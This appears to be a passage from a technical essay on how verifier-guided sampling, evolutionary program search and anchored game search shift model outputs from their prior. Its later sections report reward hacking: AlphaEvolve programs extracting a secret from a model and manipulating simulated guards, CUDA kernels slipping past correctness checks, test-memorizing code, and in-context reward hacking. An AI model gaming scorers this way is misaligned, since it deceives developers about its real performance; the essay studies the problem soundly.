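Q(a) is the average value found so far after step a, P(a) is the step's probability under the prior, N is the number of visits to the fork, n(a) is the number of those visits that took step a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for steps that have a high probability under the model and that the search has rarely tried.

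Suppose c is 1 and the search is choosing between two steps. The usual step has a prior probability of 90% and a value of 0.5, and the unusual step has a prior probability of 10% and a value of 0.6. If those values stay fixed, the unusual step receives about 1 of the first 10 visits, 32 of the first 100, and 9,100 of the first 10,000. The bonus works somewhat like a penalty for leaving the prior that weakens as the search gets longer.

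After the search, a program usually takes the most-visited step. With 100 visits, that is still the usual step. With 10,000, it is the unusual one, whose probability rises from 0.1 under the prior to 1. After twenty forks like this, the program would be certain to produce an answer that the model alone would have written once in 10²⁰ attempts. At each fork, the verifier scored the unusual step only 0.1 higher, a difference that may be smaller than the verifier's error.

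### Small errors at every step

Rohatgi and colleagues describe two cases in which a seemingly harmless error ruins word-by-word guidance. In the first, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer passes if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally common in passing answers. But the verifier overvalues any beginning that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε. When ε is 0.1, the guided model writes a 52.4% of the time and b 47.6%.

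The excess of a's grows in proportion to the length H, while random variation in their number grows only with √H, so the bias becomes easier to detect in proportion to ε√H. Someone judging from one answer whether the verifier was biased would be right about 59% of the time with 100 letters, 77% with 1,000, and 99% with 10,000. At 10,000 letters, answers with equal numbers of a's and b's are about 85,000 times rarer than they should be. Every answer still passes, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would miss the bias.

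In the second case, the model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the scorer rewards 1s strongly enough that they should make up 73% of the answer. The verifier lags by one step, giving each partial answer the correct value for that answer without its last digit. Both candidates for the next digit therefore get the same value. The guidance has no effect, and the model still writes 1s half the time, even though the verifier's estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of 2.

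Real process verifiers make larger mistakes than these. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for difficult competition problems. The process verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error on this benchmark, compared with 78.3 on an older one. Weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better as a verifier, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps, and later models may improve on that. Pandit and colleagues note that process reward models estimate whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, which is possible even when the step is incorrect.

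### Going back

The late verifier in the second case does contain useful information, since it shows whether the previous digit was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm, VGB, that can use this information because it sometimes erases what it has written. It starts with an empty answer and repeats these moves:

1. Give the option of erasing the last step a weight equal to the current beginning's value estimate.
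2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to its prior probability times the value estimate of the longer beginning.
3. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise pick one of the options at random, in proportion to the weights.

After a set number of moves, the algorithm returns the text if it is a complete answer and starts again if it is not. With the late verifier, when VGB moves from the middle of an answer, it erases the digit it has just written 65% of the time if that digit is a 0, but only 41% of the time if it is a 1.

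The erasing also cancels the verifier's errors on unfinished answers. Let p(x) be the prior probability of a beginning x, and V(x) its value estimate. If each beginning's weights are multiplied by its prior probability, the move from a beginning to its extension x has weight p(x) · V(x), and so does the move back. In the long run the algorithm makes the two moves equally often. A finished answer y has only one neighbour, the beginning one step shorter, so its share of the visits is proportional to p(y) · V(y). If the final scores are correct, finished answers appear in the right proportions however wrong the intermediate estimates were, and errors in those estimates only slow the process.

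This argument generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 to sample solutions to combinatorial problems. If every value estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the total number of moves grows roughly as H³, and a small modification reduces this to H². *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader family of random walks that can rewind. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to image generation and warns that the guarantees for sampling do not necessarily apply to search heuristics.

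Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on a small language model that they had trained to write balanced brackets, most of them square. They gave it a prompt made only of round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly, and sampled 3,000 completions with each method. Every method except the model alone used the same trained verifier.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers | Average steps |
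|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Reweighting each symbol | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-of-32, blocks of 16 symbols | 58.4% | 130 | 544 |
| Best-of-32, blocks of 4 symbols | 92.4% | 25 | 544 |
| Best-of-32, single symbols | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| Best-of-8, single symbols | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |

As the blocks became shorter, best-of-32 gained accuracy but lost nearly all its variety. At one symbol per block, all its correct completions were identical. VGB was about as accurate and found 137 different ones. Best-of-8 on single symbols was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps, but it found only 18 distinct answers.

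Rohatgi and colleagues also tested how closely the answers matched the intended distribution. For twelve unfamiliar openings, they compared the positions of opening brackets in each method's answers with those in the model's own correct completions. The average error was 0.39 with symbol-by-symbol reweighting and 0.25 with VGB, and VGB's error was lower on all twelve. When a Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer to the right distribution of list lengths, but the methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and on variety.

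A task with no trained verifier shows how guidance without erasing can go wrong. The Qwen model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The standard method blocks any token that contains the letter. It produced a sentence in which Vicky "wants to buy two hamburgars". The model had already written most of the word when the block prevented it from spelling the rest correctly, and the method could not go back and choose another food. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

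The guarantees have limits. In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished answer instead of running for a set number of moves, which they acknowledge can bias the results. When the final scores are also unreliable, they prove only that typical answers from the intended distribution do not become much too rare, so other answers, including bad ones, could still become too common.

The verifier must also be accurate on the answers the search is moving toward, and a low average error on the model's ordinary output does not guarantee this. Suppose that only answers starting with twenty 0s can pass, which a model writing random 0s and 1s produces about once in a million attempts. A verifier could be completely uninformative about what should follow those 0s and still have an average error of about one in a million. Rohatgi and colleagues construct such a case, in which one continuation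 out of a million should receive half of the probability, and no algorithm that relies on the verifier can reliably find it. Training a verifier on the model's own samples therefore gives the least assurance of accuracy when the search moves furthest from the model's ordinary output.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

VGB aims at a fixed distribution, whereas best-of-n moves further from the prior with every sample. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, make this difference their main argument for sampling. Their method, QAlign, aims at the prior reweighted by exp(score/β), which is also the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. It needs a scorer only for finished answers. The model writes an answer, and QAlign cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts the new version with probability

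min( 1, exp( (new score − old score)/β ) · old length/new length )

and otherwise keeps the old one. With β at 0.5, an equally long answer that scores one point lower has a 13.5% chance of acceptance. After many rounds, QAlign takes a vote among the versions it has passed through, or for open-ended text returns the one most similar to the others.

Faria and Smith applied it to Tülu 3 8B, an open model trained on example answers but not on preferences. Each method used 1,024 samples per question. The last row shows a version that was also trained on preferences, using DPO.

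| Method | Average over five benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5% | 45.3% |
| Majority vote | 62.3% | 43.7% |
| Vote weighted by score | 59.2% | 46.1% |
| QAlign | 67.1% | 51.5% |
| Majority vote after DPO training | 65.6% | 45.4% |

QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-n overstates the benefit of sampling, because QAlign also votes. Majority voting is a fairer comparison, and QAlign leads it by 4.8 points. The weighted vote targets the same distribution as QAlign but draws all its answers from the prior, so it does badly when the prior rarely produces high-scoring ones. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, with a scorer trained for the task, best-of-n did better than QAlign at first, but its error rate began to rise as computation increased, while QAlign kept improving.

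Other recent work also favours some randomness. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) accepts or redraws each step at random, with probabilities based on the verifier's ratings, instead of always taking the highest-rated step, on the grounds that a wider search can select overrated steps. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues studied selection among whole answers and found that rejection sampling works better when the output has to stay close to the model, and best-of-n when it may move further away.

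A fixed target can still be far from the prior. With β at 0.5, scoring five points higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A single answer mistakenly given an extremely high score could dominate the distribution, as it could in reinforcement learning. QAlign prevents extra computation from making this worse, but the developer still has to choose a safe β.

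### From distributions to dispositions

These experiments measured accuracy, variety and closeness to an intended distribution, using tasks with brackets and list lengths, and benchmark questions. None measured whether guidance made a model more deceptive or flattering. The closest test was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. QAlign's higher score on it is encouraging, but the score concerns factual answers and depends on a reward model that favoured the true ones.

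Mathematically, exact sampling with a pass-or-fail scorer produces each trait at the same rate as it already occurs among the model's passing answers. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. Exact sampling therefore doesn't change the tone, opinions or honesty found among passing answers, or the share that pass by cheating.

When guidance is inexact, distributional error is a poor measure of how much a model's dispositions have changed. If the letters a and b in Rohatgi and colleagues' first case stand for warm and neutral sentences, a 10% bias raises the share of warm sentences only from 50% to 52.4%. No reader would notice that change, yet over 10,000 sentences the biased and unbiased distributions hardly overlap. The bias has more effect on extreme answers, raising the share of 100-sentence answers with more than 60 warm sentences from 1.8% to about 5%.

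How far a trait can grow also depends on how many steps express it. The verifier's bias affects a decision to cheat only once if the decision is made in one step, but it affects a slant at every sentence that can strengthen it. Step-by-step guidance therefore seems able to amplify gradual manipulation, or a long plan made of individually ordinary steps, more than a single blatant act. This is an inference from the mathematics, and testing it would require counting such traits in the same model's answers with and without guidance.

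## Search loops that feed winners back to the model

In each round, evolutionary program search puts the best programs found so far into the model's prompt, with an instruction to write a better one. Best-of-n and tree search start from the same prompt however many answers they sample.

### How the loop works

The user of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns a score. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats four steps:

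1. Draw a parent program and a few others from a database of earlier programs, favouring those with good scores.
2. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and a request to improve the parent.
3. Have a language model propose edits, and apply them to the parent.
4. Run the new program, score it, and store it in the database if it is promising.

The first version used two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose weights stayed fixed. One sample prompt, for a program that classifies images, includes the code of an earlier attempt, which reached 79.6% accuracy, and the code of the current one, which reached 86.2%.

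These scores weaken one argument for search, which is that the model can't adapt to the scorer. That holds for best-of-n, where the model receives nothing from the scorer. In this loop, the prompt contains evidence about what the scorer rewards, and a model that is good at continuing patterns can use that evidence without any change to its weights.

### A moving starting point

Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample from the same prompt. In a loop, each round's winners go into the next round's prompt, so this limit applies only within a round. After several rounds, the prompt may contain a program that the model would almost never have written from the original prompt.

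Suppose an excellent program differs from the starting one by 15 changes, each of which raises the score, and the model makes the next change in 1% of attempts once the prompt contains the previous ones. The loop then needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,500 in all. If the model had to make all 15 changes at once, and the chances multiplied, it would succeed once in 10³⁰ attempts, so 1,500 independent samples would hardly help. Fifteen changes is realistic, since Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) reported that one set of changes that led to faster matrix multiplication took 15 mutations.

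Selection over many rounds still has a limit, but a much higher one. The limit is relative to a second loop that feeds back a random candidate from each round instead of the best one. If each round chooses one of n candidates, selection over T rounds can make a particular sequence of winners at most nᵀ times as likely as in the second loop. For 100 candidates and 15 rounds, that is 10³⁰. But the second loop would also drift away from the model's behaviour under the original prompt, because the model's output depends on the text fed back to it, and no power of n limits that drift.

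One sentence in the prompt can have a large effect. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve twice on a problem in finite geometry. Without hints, its constructions fell far short of the best known. When they included in the prompt how good a construction was possible, the system immediately produced much better ones and eventually matched the known result.

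In the standard mode, the language model writes a program that searches for the answer, rather than writing the answer itself. That program may test millions of candidates within its time limit, so the final object can be one to which the language model itself would assign almost no probability.

The loop can reach this far only where partial progress raises the score. If a program scores no better until all 15 changes are in place, the loop has nothing to select. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have used the number of touching cylinders as the score, but a score based on distances led to faster and better results. Feedback is also not always needed. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. Where that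 is true, a developer can get the same result from independent sampling and keep the n-fold ceiling.

### Results beyond the human record

The method's first well-known success was FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch beat the best known bounds for cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and found better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files, up to hundreds of lines long, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

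Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

Georgiev and colleagues extended the test to 67 problems. One was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier team had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but could not find them in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, after the researchers suggested that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

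So a loop around fixed models can produce things that no person had produced. Georgiev and colleagues judged that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to assemble from standard ideas. They thought it was the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. If they are right, AlphaEvolve surpasses people mainly by searching for longer than they would. Expert advice in the prompt nearly always improved its results.

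### Programs that exploit the scorer

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some flaws came from approximation. A scorer can't check that a function is positive everywhere, so it might check a finite list of points, and the search can then find functions that dip below zero between them. In mathematics, a stricter check of the final object can often catch such exploits. For one set of constructions, the researchers had a second AI system write a proof and a third translate it into Lean.

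A scorer can also leave out something its author took for granted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints that would guide the system to valid solutions.

The most striking exploits occurred when the evolved programs could call language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could ask simple questions of a cheap model that had access to it. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function, but some phrasings led it to do so anyway. The best programs were then the ones that extracted the answer fastest, until the researchers restricted the model's replies to "yes" and "no".

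In the other game, a program questioned three guards, played by cheap models, to find a prize of $110. The loop soon found questions that logically guarantee the prize, but they earned only $83 on average because the guards could not follow them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The language model then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. Increasingly manipulative questions earned $96, $98, $103 and finally $110. The loop built on each small gain, just as it would have built on an honest improvement.

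### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a loop for writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Each prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed a correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and several language models then proposed four new ones (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). On the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, the median kernel ran 1.34 times as fast as the standard PyTorch code. On the project page, Sakana also announced speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

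Outsiders could not reproduce the largest gains. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the kernels and helped Sakana discover that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company's statement, printed in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says this happened "in a number of cases", and the amended paper says "a small percentage". Sakana closed the loophole and revised the paper. The revised abstract claims speed-ups of at least 50 times for certain operations, and the medians are unchanged. If Sakana recalculated the medians, the exploits had mainly affected the extreme results, which a search tends to select and companies then advertise.

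The correction was not enough. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the loop on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when they excluded flawed tasks.

In two of Lange and colleagues' examples, the kernels give correct answers. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except along the main diagonal. The benchmark's own code does this wastefully, so a kernel that just rescales each row ran 51 times as fast. The revised abstract had used this operation to illustrate its speed-ups of at least 50 times. Another task includes a softmax step, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that sum to 1. In this task the list always has one member, so the step always gives 1. The winning kernel replaced the step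 with that constant and ran 124 times as fast. Lange and colleagues call these kernels "cheating", in quotation marks. A human engineer who noticed these flaws would probably report that the tasks were badly designed, but a loop that returns only code and a score has no way to do so.

### Feedback without selection

A model's output can drift towards what the scorer rewards even when nothing selects among candidates. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used one language model as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored and commented on an essay, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Each round produced one draft, so n was 1, and the n-fold ceiling would have allowed no change if the prompt had stayed the same.

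With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who used the same criteria and rated the last drafts as worse than earlier ones. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human graders when it judged each essay without the earlier conversation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human graders' was statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history, and larger when they shared more of it. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and human scores rose for later drafts. Pan and colleagues call the effect in-context reward hacking and suggest that the shared history leads author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way, which would mean that the loop changed how the judge scored as well as which drafts the author was likely to write.

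The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar cause in training, where a model can change until it produces outputs that its evaluator can't judge reliably. Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that a changing prompt can have the same effect.

Longer searches do not reliably correct the problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see the tests of individual features, but the tests that combined features were hidden. An outer search repeatedly chose a version of the program for the agent to improve. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The typical gap never closed as the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew.

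Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program that fails the hidden tests may just be unfinished. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. But some cases were clearly exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

### Does the exploit come from the model or the search?

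A loop can find an exploit even if the model never tries to cheat. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among the common exploits. Such a kernel can pass if the evaluation code reads its output from reused memory that still holds the right answer. A programmer could write one by accident, through a bug that prevents the kernel from running. Sakana's archive contains about 120 kernels per task. If one kernel in 1,000 had this bug, such kernels would appear in about 28 of the 250 tasks, and the search would select one each time because doing nothing is very fast.

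*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the selection of parents and spread to the rest of the population. The parents go into the model's prompt, and a model trained to imitate will copy a bug that happens to score well as readily as a good algorithm.

The prompt may leave out the rule that the model's program breaks. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. One winning program did nothing, and it won because the evaluator never checked whether it stayed within its memory budget. Another changed code that was supposed to be off limits, but the default prompt did not mention the markers that set those limits.

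In other cases the model seems to contribute. The plan to attack the guards was explicit, though the model wrote it under instructions to raise the score. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code in ordinary programming tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training. If models learned these strategies through reinforcement learning against automatic scorers, a purely imitative model might use them much less.

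An experimenter could separate the two sources by first counting exploits among single samples from the original prompt, before any winners are added to it. If exploits are as rare there as ordinary bugs, the loop is responsible for how common they become later. SpecBench is a partial version of this test because it records the gap at every step. Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps that grew later in the search, which suggests that the search added to any tendency to exploit that the agents already had.

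A second test would vary what the model is told about the scorer. The experimenter could tell the model in half the prompts that the evaluation code clears its memory before each run, and in the other half that it does not, then count the do-nothing kernels before any selection. If these kernels are accidental, they should be about equally common in both halves. If they are more common when the model is told that the memory is not cleared, and so that a do-nothing kernel could score well, the model is producing them to get a better score.

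Concealment would be further evidence. Selection amplifies a trait only if it is related to the score, and a program's comments do not affect how fast it runs. If exploits carried misleading comments more often than other programs did, a search that scored only speed would probably not be the cause.

This last test stops working if the loop includes an inspector that reads the code. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering*, has a separate agent examine each candidate and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. That keeps obvious exploits from spreading, but the exploits the inspector misses survive, so the loop may now select for code that looks innocent. To find out whether the model itself hides its exploits, an experimenter would have to run the inspector without letting its verdicts affect the search.

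## Board games and Diplomacy: strength measured against human likeness

In board games, researchers can measure both strength and human likeness in the same system. They can judge how strong search has made a program by its wins, and how human-like it remains by how often it makes the choices people made in the same positions in recorded games.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row near the edge of the board. Go tradition strongly disfavours such a move at that stage, and professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and the match. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, the program's policy network had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a person would choose that move.

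AlphaGo's policy network was an imitative model, trained to predict experts' moves. A second network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. The tree search combined the two, using a rule that gave only a very small bonus to moves to which the policy network assigned low probability. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome this. If the search was certain to play it, the move's probability rose from 0.0001 under the policy network to 1, an increase of 9.2 nats in log probability.

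Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" until he saw this move. The move shows that a search can override a human prior, but not how often this happens. People also play moves to which such a network assigns a very low probability. With about 325 empty points on the board at that stage of a game, experts could choose moves rated at one in ten thousand or lower up to 3% of the time, if the network's probabilities are accurate. Testing whether a program plays like a person requires comparing its choices with people's over many positions.

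### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compares strength with human likeness in chess. It introduces Maia, a set of nine models trained to imitate human players, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength on the website Lichess. Chess ratings measure strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points. Maia1100 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, who are below average on Lichess, and Maia1900 from players rated 1900 to 1999, who are well above average.

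*Move matching* measures how often a model's likeliest move is the one a person played. Positions offer more than 30 legal moves on average. The Maia models matched up to 53% of moves. Versions of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, matched 33 to 41%, and versions of Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Each Maia model did best on players close to the skill level it had learned from, and Maia predicted people's blunders better than Leela did.

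Stockfish plays worse when it looks fewer moves ahead, but the versions that looked furthest ahead were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. A program can therefore match a person's results while choosing quite different moves, so strength and human likeness are separate measurements.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried adding a tree search to Maia. Only ten playouts (the simulated lines of play from which the search learns) reduced its accuracy at matching human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers concluded that search makes human moves harder to predict correctly and left it out.

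### Search with an anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that this depends on how strongly the search favours human moves. They built on a result by Jean-Bastien Grill and others, who had shown that the usual form of Monte Carlo tree search approximately solves an optimization problem. Let p(a) be the probability of a move a under the imitative model, s(a) its probability after the search, and Q(a) its estimated value. The search approximately maximizes

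Σ s(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / s(a) )

The first sum is the expected value of the move. The second is a KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order from before. It penalizes departures from the imitative model, which Jacob and colleagues call the *anchor policy*. The penalty's strength, λ, is about c/√N, where N is the number of playouts and c is the constant in the search rule that sets the bonus for likely moves. A developer can therefore adjust c to choose how human the search should be.

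For example, suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the second is better by 0.2 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With 50 playouts, the formula gives the better move a probability of 11% when c is 10, 22% when c is 2, and 69% when c is 0.5.

Jacob and colleagues used three Maia models for chess and, for Go, a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Every search used 50 playouts. The table shows how often each model predicted the moves of players at the level it had learned from. The last column shows the score of Maia1900 with search over 1,000 games against Maia1900 without search, counting a draw as half a win.

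| Anchoring | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go model | Maia1900's win rate against itself without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 (strongest) | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% |
| c = 0.5 (weakest) | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% |

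With search at c = 1, Maia1900 won 92.2% of games against the same model without search, a gain of about 430 rating points, and predicted human moves slightly better. At c = 0.5 it was slightly stronger still, but it predicted human moves worse than the original model did. In Go, the model with search at c = 1 won 94.6% of games and also predicted human moves better.

Search can make an imitative model more humanlike because people search too. Maia picks a move without looking ahead, and Jacob and colleagues note that Maia1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. Search restores some of that lookahead. The gains were also larger when people had more time to think. Maia1900 gained 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 1.7 in ten-minute games.

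Weaker players seem to calculate less, and any substantial search made Maia1100 worse at matching their moves. Search helped more when Jacob and colleagues used Maia1100 to predict players stronger than those it had learned from. So at least part of the effect of search is to make Maia1100 resemble a different, better player. A developer who wanted to preserve the habits of 1100-rated players would count this as drift, although the new behaviour is still human.

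Jacob and colleagues also measured the average training penalty on human moves, which depends on the probability the model gave to the move the person played, while move matching considers only the model's most likely move. For Maia1900, the penalty fell from 1.440 to 1.418 nats with c = 2 and rose to 1.529 with c = 0.5. The penalty equals the model's KL divergence from human play plus a constant, so the moderate search (c = 2) moved the model away from its prior and 0.022 nats closer to human play, which shows that some drift from the prior can make the imitation more accurate.

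Jacob and colleagues attribute the opposite finding by McIlroy-Young and colleagues to search settings taken from a standard engine, which developers choose for strength. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the loss was at most 3.7 points even with the weakest anchoring Jacob and colleagues tested. Programs also differ in the value they assign to moves they have not yet tried, and some count them as losses. With ten playouts, most moves remain untried, so this choice could have a large effect.

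### Later chess models

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested anchored search against people in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million Lichess games to predict a player's next move, how long the player would think, and who would win. It searched longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer, averaging 50 playouts per move. Everything that guided the search, including the estimates of who was winning, came from human games.

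Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated 2500, the model without search performed at a rating of 2136, although Zhang and colleagues had instructed it to play at its opponent's level. With adaptive search it reached 2528, nearly 400 points higher. Search did not measurably reduce human likeness. The model's likeliest move matched the human one 55.9% of the time with search and 55.7% without, and search improved the match for players rated 2300 or higher.

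A search with the same computation spread evenly over all positions also matched 55.9% of human moves, but its performance rating against the same class of opponent was only 2318, which is 210 points lower. Some players praised Allie for making human mistakes, while others complained of late blunders and long pauses over obvious moves. All knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their impressions.

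*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses search to predict people's moves rather than to beat them. The system starts from Maia-3, a newer model that uses the architecture in *Chessformer* (2026) and that Carlson calls the most accurate predictor of human moves. Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has Stockfish evaluate them, and passes the evaluations to a small network trained to predict which move the person played. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson trained matched versions with and without Stockfish's evaluations and found that the evaluations caused the gain. They helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the person avoided. Carlson found the same pattern in Go.

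This supports the idea that very strong players' choices depend on calculation that an imitative model doesn't reproduce. The gain was under 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but this is poor evidence that they calculate less, because Carlson had engine evaluations in that range only for slower games, about 6% of the data. The result for the top group rests on 105 players. Carlson removed known engine accounts and rule-breakers, which had supplied most of the raw data at that level, but any undetected cheats would make people look more like engines than they are.

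### Anchored search in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for territory. They reveal their orders at the same time, so the best action depends on what the others do, and ordinary tree search doesn't apply. Players also need allies, so a program that ignores human conventions may play badly against humans even if its moves would be excellent among copies of itself.

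For this game Jacob and colleagues designed *piKL-Hedge*. It assumes that each player i wants to maximize

Uᵢ = uᵢ − λ · KL(sᵢ, pᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected reward, sᵢ is the player's distribution over actions, pᵢ is the anchor policy, and the KL divergence is in its usual order. The imitative model first proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The algorithm then simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player chooses orders at random, favouring those that did well in earlier rounds and those the anchor considers likely. The final policy is the average over all rounds. If the other players' behaviour settles down, the result is the reweighted distribution of ideal KL-penalized reinforcement learning, with Q(a) as the score and λ in place of β.

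Jacob and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average policy's divergence from the anchor is at most

(1/λ) · ( R/T + D )

where D is the range of possible rewards and R, the player's *regret*, is how much better the best fixed policy would have done over those rounds. With a suitable setting R/T shrinks to zero, which leaves D/λ. The reason is simple. A player who follows the anchor exactly pays no penalty and gives up at most D in reward, so it can't be worthwhile to pay a penalty larger than D.

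The bound is loose. Rewards in this version of Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so with λ at 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, and a single action could become thousands of times as likely. With λ at 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to matter in practice. The evidence that the search stays close to human play therefore comes from the measurements, not the bound.

Jacob and colleagues tested a version of Diplomacy without messages. With λ at 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as well as the imitative model and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With λ at 0.001, it was stronger still but predicted human orders less well. It still beat searches with no anchor, by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Those searches had chosen from the same kind of shortlist of human-like actions, so limiting a search to such actions is not enough to make it choose them about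 as often as people would.

Anchoring also helped a little when Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players from a pool of eight programs. The anchored search averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for the best unanchored search and 7.9% for the imitative model.

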